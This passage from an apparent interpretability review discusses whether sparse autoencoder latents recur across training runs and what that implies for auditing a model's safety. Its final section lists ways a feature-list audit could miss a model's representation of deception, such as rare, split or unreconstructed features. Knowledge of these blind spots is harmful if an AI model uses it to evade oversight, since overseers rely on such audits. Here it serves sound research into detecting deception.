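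Recurrence is therefore a better filter than an explanation score, and it gives good reason to think that stable latents depend on what the model has learned. But it does not show that each stable latent is one of the model's own units. In the two-feature example, the blended latent also depends on the model, because it exists only where the model's features tend to occur together. On a random network, it would disappear along with the true latents.

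The collapse in stability comes from GPT-2, but the high explanation scores come from Pythia. Measuring both on the same SAEs would show how often an easily explained latent fails to recur on a random network.

### Real features that only some runs learn

A latent's failure to recur across runs is weak evidence that it is not one of the model's own units. Suppose a model has 40,000 equally useful features and each dictionary has room for 20,000. If each run learns a random half, a latent has a 50% chance of a match in another run, even though every latent represents a real feature.

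The nine Pythia dictionaries showed that real runs aren't equally likely to learn every feature, but a long tail of rare features could produce much the same result. Suppose all the Pythia latents with no match in the eight other runs, about 11,500 per dictionary, represent features that any given run has a 5% chance of learning. There would then have to be about 350,000 such features, of which each run learns about 17,000. This seems a lot for a small model with 768-dimensional activations, but nobody knows enough about its features to rule it out.

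If dictionaries disagreed mainly because they lacked room, wider ones should agree more. They did at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, but at most later layers the share of stable latents fell with width. Lack of room may therefore explain much of the disagreement in early layers and less of it in later ones. This test is imperfect, though, because wider dictionaries also split features more finely, which can lower agreement for reasons unrelated to room.

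Adding run B's unmatched latents to run A one at a time, known as stitching, could separate the explanations more directly. If run A's error falls, that would mean run A had left something out, whereas a rise would mean it already covers the same part of the activations with different latents, as in a rotated subspace. The result may well differ from latent to latent.

Some latents that rarely recur still correspond to something outside the dictionary, such as the protein latents that fire on known functional sites. The property these latents detect is real, but only an intervention on the protein model could show that the model uses those particular directions.

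### What counts as the same result

Part of the dispute is about what runs have to agree on. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the superposition survey, which largely the same group wrote, as concluding that the reproducibility of latents depends on the training objective, the initialization and the level at which researchers compare runs.

They support the last point with a simpler model, a linear autoencoder that reconstructs *x* as *WEx* with no sparsity at all. For any invertible matrix *V*,

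$$W E x = (W V^{-1})(V E)\,x,$$

so countless pairs of encoder and decoder give the same output. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, it preserves the quantity $EE^\top - W^\top W$, which the random starting weights determine. Two runs therefore keep a trace of their different starts however much data they see. In the experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on the distances between inputs at any finite sample size. With a penalty on the weights, or with the encoder and decoder tied together, agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples onward. Agreement on the subspace was reliable at those sizes whichever way the researchers trained.

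SAEs have far fewer exact symmetries, and the paper predicts by analogy that their starting weights and penalties decide whether runs agree on single directions within a shared subspace, but matter much less for whether runs agree on the subspace itself. The prediction about subspaces fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. The prediction about single directions fits the higher agreement under an L1 or weight penalty, though most of the gain in the weight-penalty experiments seemed to come from dead latents.

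If a penalty selects one direction from many equally good ones, then finding that direction repeatedly under the same penalty is weak evidence that it has a special role in the model, where all of these directions may be equivalent.

### Checking safety from a list of features

The hope of checking a model's safety by listing its features depends most on the inference from absence. An auditor might find no latent for deception, even though the model represents it, for any of these reasons:

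- The run didn't learn a latent for the feature, perhaps because it is rare in the training text.
- The dictionary spread the feature over many narrower latents, none of which has a description that mentions deception.
- Too small a *k* blended it into latents with other descriptions.
- It lies in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Training more dictionaries helps mainly when runs miss a feature by chance. If each run has a 10% chance of learning the feature, ten runs will all miss it 35% of the time, and bringing that probability below 5% takes 29 runs. The auditor also doesn't know the true chance per run. If the objective causes the miss, every run can miss the feature in the same way, and agreement among a hundred dictionaries would make the auditor more confident without revealing the missing feature.

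Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for claims about what is present. If a latent separates deceptive text from honest text, the information that distinguishes them is in the activations, whether or not another run learns that latent. If removing the latent also changes the model's behavior, and the effect holds up against suitable controls, the auditor has found something worth investigating. The auditor can then treat the combined latents of several runs as a list of leads. A longer list is an advantage because the list doesn't need to be complete.

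Recurrence still helps in deciding which latents to investigate when there are too many to check. The random-network control suggests that latents found in most runs are more likely to reflect something learned. But the protein latents are a reason not to discard the others, particularly in a search for something rare.

How useful a stable latent is as a lead depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and require an intervention for claims near the top. Matching latents across runs involves no intervention on the model, so even perfect recurrence can't by itself show that the model uses a direction.

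An auditor may not need a dictionary to check for a danger that someone can name in advance. A probe trained on labelled examples tests directly whether the property is readable from the activations, whether or not an SAE has a latent for it. But a probe can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to label, and finding those was the main attraction of a complete list.
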